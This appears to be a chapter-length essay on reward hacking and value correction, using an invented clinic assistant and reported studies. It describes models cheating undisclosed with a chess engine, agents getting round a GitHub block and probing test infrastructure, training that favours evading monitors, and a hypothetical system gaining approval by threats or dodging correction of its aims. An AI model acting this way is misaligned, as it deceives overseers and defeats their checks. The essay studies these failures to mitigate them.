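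A patch works best when the failure has one known cause. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ability to play chess against a strong program. In all 20 attempts, Astra used a chess engine to choose its moves without disclosing it. Hoang suspected that a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of "your ability". After Hoang defined the phrase as the model's own reasoning, Astra didn't use the engine in any of five attempts, and lost. Five attempts are too few to rule out occasional cheating, since a model that cheated 45% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of not cheating in any of them. But the change from every attempt to none suggests that much of the problem was the wording.

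The developer should replace the concept when patches fix little beyond the tested cases. This happened when Anthropic trained Claude on traps like those in its test, and teaching Claude the reasons for good behavior worked better. Replacement takes the longest, because the new concept has to go through the same checks as the old one.

### The limits of patching

Each patch rules out a known failure, but the list of possible failures has no clear end. The person with the wish-granting machine had the same problem. Patching is still tempting because it is quick and each patch visibly works.

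The developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and their agents then tried to get around the block with other commands, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested whether instructions could stop 22 models from cheating on cybersecurity exercises. Without these instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviors and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. They reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Four cheated more under some of the instructions than without them. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers towards probing the test's infrastructure.

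Audits can also give a rough estimate of how likely the next failure is to be of a kind not yet on the list. Suppose that 1,000 audited explanations include 120 failures. Ninety leave out a warning, 24 give the wrong dose, and the other six each have a different problem that occurs only once. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of failures. This puts the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind at about 6/120, or 5%. The estimate applies only while the system stays the same. A patch changes which replies score highest, so the clinic would need new audits after each one.

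Penalties can make the remaining failures harder to find. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, December 2026) analyzes agents that earn a reward for completing a task and lose some of it when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a rule. If breaking the rule still raises their average reward after penalties, training can favor treating the rule as an obstacle to get around. More training can also make the agents better at evading the monitor.

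The table applies this reasoning to three kinds of reply at the clinic. The numbers are invented, and the penalty for a flagged reply is 4 points.

| Reply | Satisfaction score | Chance of being flagged | Average score after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and complete | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| Openly false reassurance | 3 | 90% | −0.6 |
| Warning quietly left out | 2 | 5% | 1.8 |

Adding a penalty shifts training from favoring openly false reassurance to favoring replies that leave out warnings, and doctors are less likely to notice the omission. A penalty above 20 would make the clear reply the best choice, but only if the monitor never flags clear replies by mistake. If it flags 5% of them, the penalty lowers the average score of clear replies as much as that of replies without warnings, so no penalty can change which of the two ranks higher.

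Gans and Holden find that rare, random audits are enough to deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance which work will be audited. A developer, unlike an employer, can set penalties as large as necessary. But if an agent can erase the evidence, the developer has to make concealment harder or cheating less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping.

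Giving an agent credit for stopping suits tasks that it has no honest way to complete, but it would work badly for the replies in the table. Referring the patient to a doctor would have to earn more than 1.8 points to outscore a reply that omits the warning. It would then also outscore a clear reply, so the assistant would refer everyone.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a training method meant to avoid penalties. When a monitor detects a hack, GRAFT confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), then removes that set after training. In the paper's experiments, this prevented hacks, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors,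 so we don't yet know whether GRAFT would work on an agent that can plan around its monitor.

### Correcting too much or too little

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that training a system once and then leaving its aims alone, as someone who distrusts repeated corrections might prefer to do, has its own dangers. He is writing about a future kind of AI that would learn continuously, somewhat as a brain does, with one part learning facts about the world and another learning what to want. A person does the first kind of learning when they hear that Kampala is the capital of Uganda, and the second when they enjoy a new activity and come to want to do it again.

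Too much correction brings the system's goals closer to its reward function, including the errors in that function. If the reward includes human approval, a capable system could learn to obtain approval by threatening people. With too little correction, the system keeps whatever goals it happened to learn first and has to apply them in situations that never arose during training, where the concepts behind them may splinter. Byrnes thinks that stopping all such learning at a fixed time is too crude and that limiting only certain kinds of update in certain situations is more promising, but admits to having no elegant solution.

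The system might also interfere with the decision by avoiding experiences that would change what it wants, much as a person may refuse to try cigarettes to avoid addiction. Developers would welcome this if the system's aims were already good, but it would also protect bad aims from correction.

Readers of Byrnes's argument objected that today's language models don't work like this. They pointed out that these models can already reason about unfamiliar moral questions, partly because they have learned from a great deal of human writing. Byrnes agrees that current models are basically fine and credits this mostly to their imitation of people, but expects reinforcement learning to have a growing influence.

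The basic dilemma still applies to simpler systems. OpenAI made GPT-4o worse by adding a new source of correction, but if a clinic never corrected its assistant, the assistant would eventually explain outdated treatments. A developer can at least measure both dangers. It can use tests that play no part in training to see whether the latest correction did harm, and regularly check recent cases to see whether the system has fallen behind. Neither method would help much against a system that was deliberately hiding its aims.

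### Acemoglu's case for narrow tasks

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) draws on recent failures in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* to argue that companies are producing a "distorted intelligence" by relentlessly training models to raise imperfect numbers such as user approval and benchmark scores. Companies retrain the whole model for each new skill, so learning to score well at coding may distort how it behaves elsewhere. Acemoglu recommends confining models to clearly defined areas, such as legal work, and giving them simpler metrics that are harder to game.

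Acemoglu suspects that narrow training distorts a whole model, and some evidence supports this. Faisal mentions Anthropic research in which models that had learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Vaid's agents also carried cheating from one problem to another, although they learned it from examples in their records, not from training.

Confining a system to a narrow range of situations also lets people check its value concept much more thoroughly than they could across everything a general chatbot might encounter. But a confined system still needs general knowledge. A legal assistant may hear from a frightened client who mentions violence at home, and an assistant that knows only contract law would respond badly. Acemoglu allows for applications that use only some of a general model's abilities, which seems more practical than training a separate model for every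 field.

The case for simpler metrics is weaker, because a simple metric can still be easy to game. A thumbs-up is about as simple as a metric can be, and the boat that circled the lagoon in OpenAI's experiment was playing a single game for a single score. Atinafu and Cohen (2026) consider it a structural weakness to judge agents by a single number when they build machine-learning models. An agent can raise that number by changing the code that calculates it or by looking at the held-out test data. But people can more easily see what a simple metric omits, so it can work well if the task is narrow, the agent can't alter the measurement, and someone checks the result in another way.

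Acemoglu also asks whose objectives an AI system should serve, since AI executives have different interests from workers and from people in poorer countries. Narrowing the task or improving the metric would not answer that question.

### The clinic's response

Suppose further audits at the invented clinic confirm that the pass rate fell from 92% with unselected drafts to 88% with drafts from the better half. Phone calls also show that patients who receive the selected replies understand their treatment less well. Most of the failed explanations leave out a warning about a medicine. The value concept has broken down, and the clinic can respond in several ways.

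| Response | What the clinic would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | Send a single unselected draft, as before | Some replies will be clumsy again |
| Stop | Have nurses explain treatments | Patients wait longer |
| Narrow the range | Select drafts for diet plans and test results, but not medicines | Other kinds of omission may remain |
| Reduce the pressure | Choose from the best 18 of 20 drafts instead of the best ten | Little of the benefit remains |
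| Patch the score | Reject drafts that lack the warnings required for a medicine | Doctors must keep the list of warnings up to date |
| Replace the concept | Rank drafts by what patients are likely to be able to explain a week later | The clinic needs many more phone calls |

On the first day, the clinic goes back to unselected drafts, because it already knows how they perform. It also has to contact patients who received selected explanations of medicines that carry serious warnings, because changing the software doesn't correct what they have already read.

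Reducing the selection pressure would be safe but would help very little. Choosing from the best 18 of 20 drafts could raise the failure rate from 8% to at most 8.9%, but it would discard only the two lowest-scoring drafts.

The missing warnings are better suited to a patch because doctors can list all the warnings each medicine requires. The clinic should use the list to reject drafts before sending them, not as a penalty in training, where the assistant could learn to evade it. Selection can still favor drafts that mention a warning in a way patients won't notice, so the clinic tries the patched system on a random share of its patients and audits the replies they receive before extending it to the rest.

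If those audits find that the failures have shifted to something not on the list, such as playing down a side effect, I think the clinic should stop adding patches and measure what patients understand instead of how satisfied they are. Understanding is closer to the purpose of an explanation, though patients could still score well by correctly repeating bad advice.

The clinic decides in advance to switch the assistant off if a reply leads someone to ignore a serious symptom and doctors can't quickly find out who else received similar advice. It authorizes one doctor to do this without waiting for the satisfaction figures.
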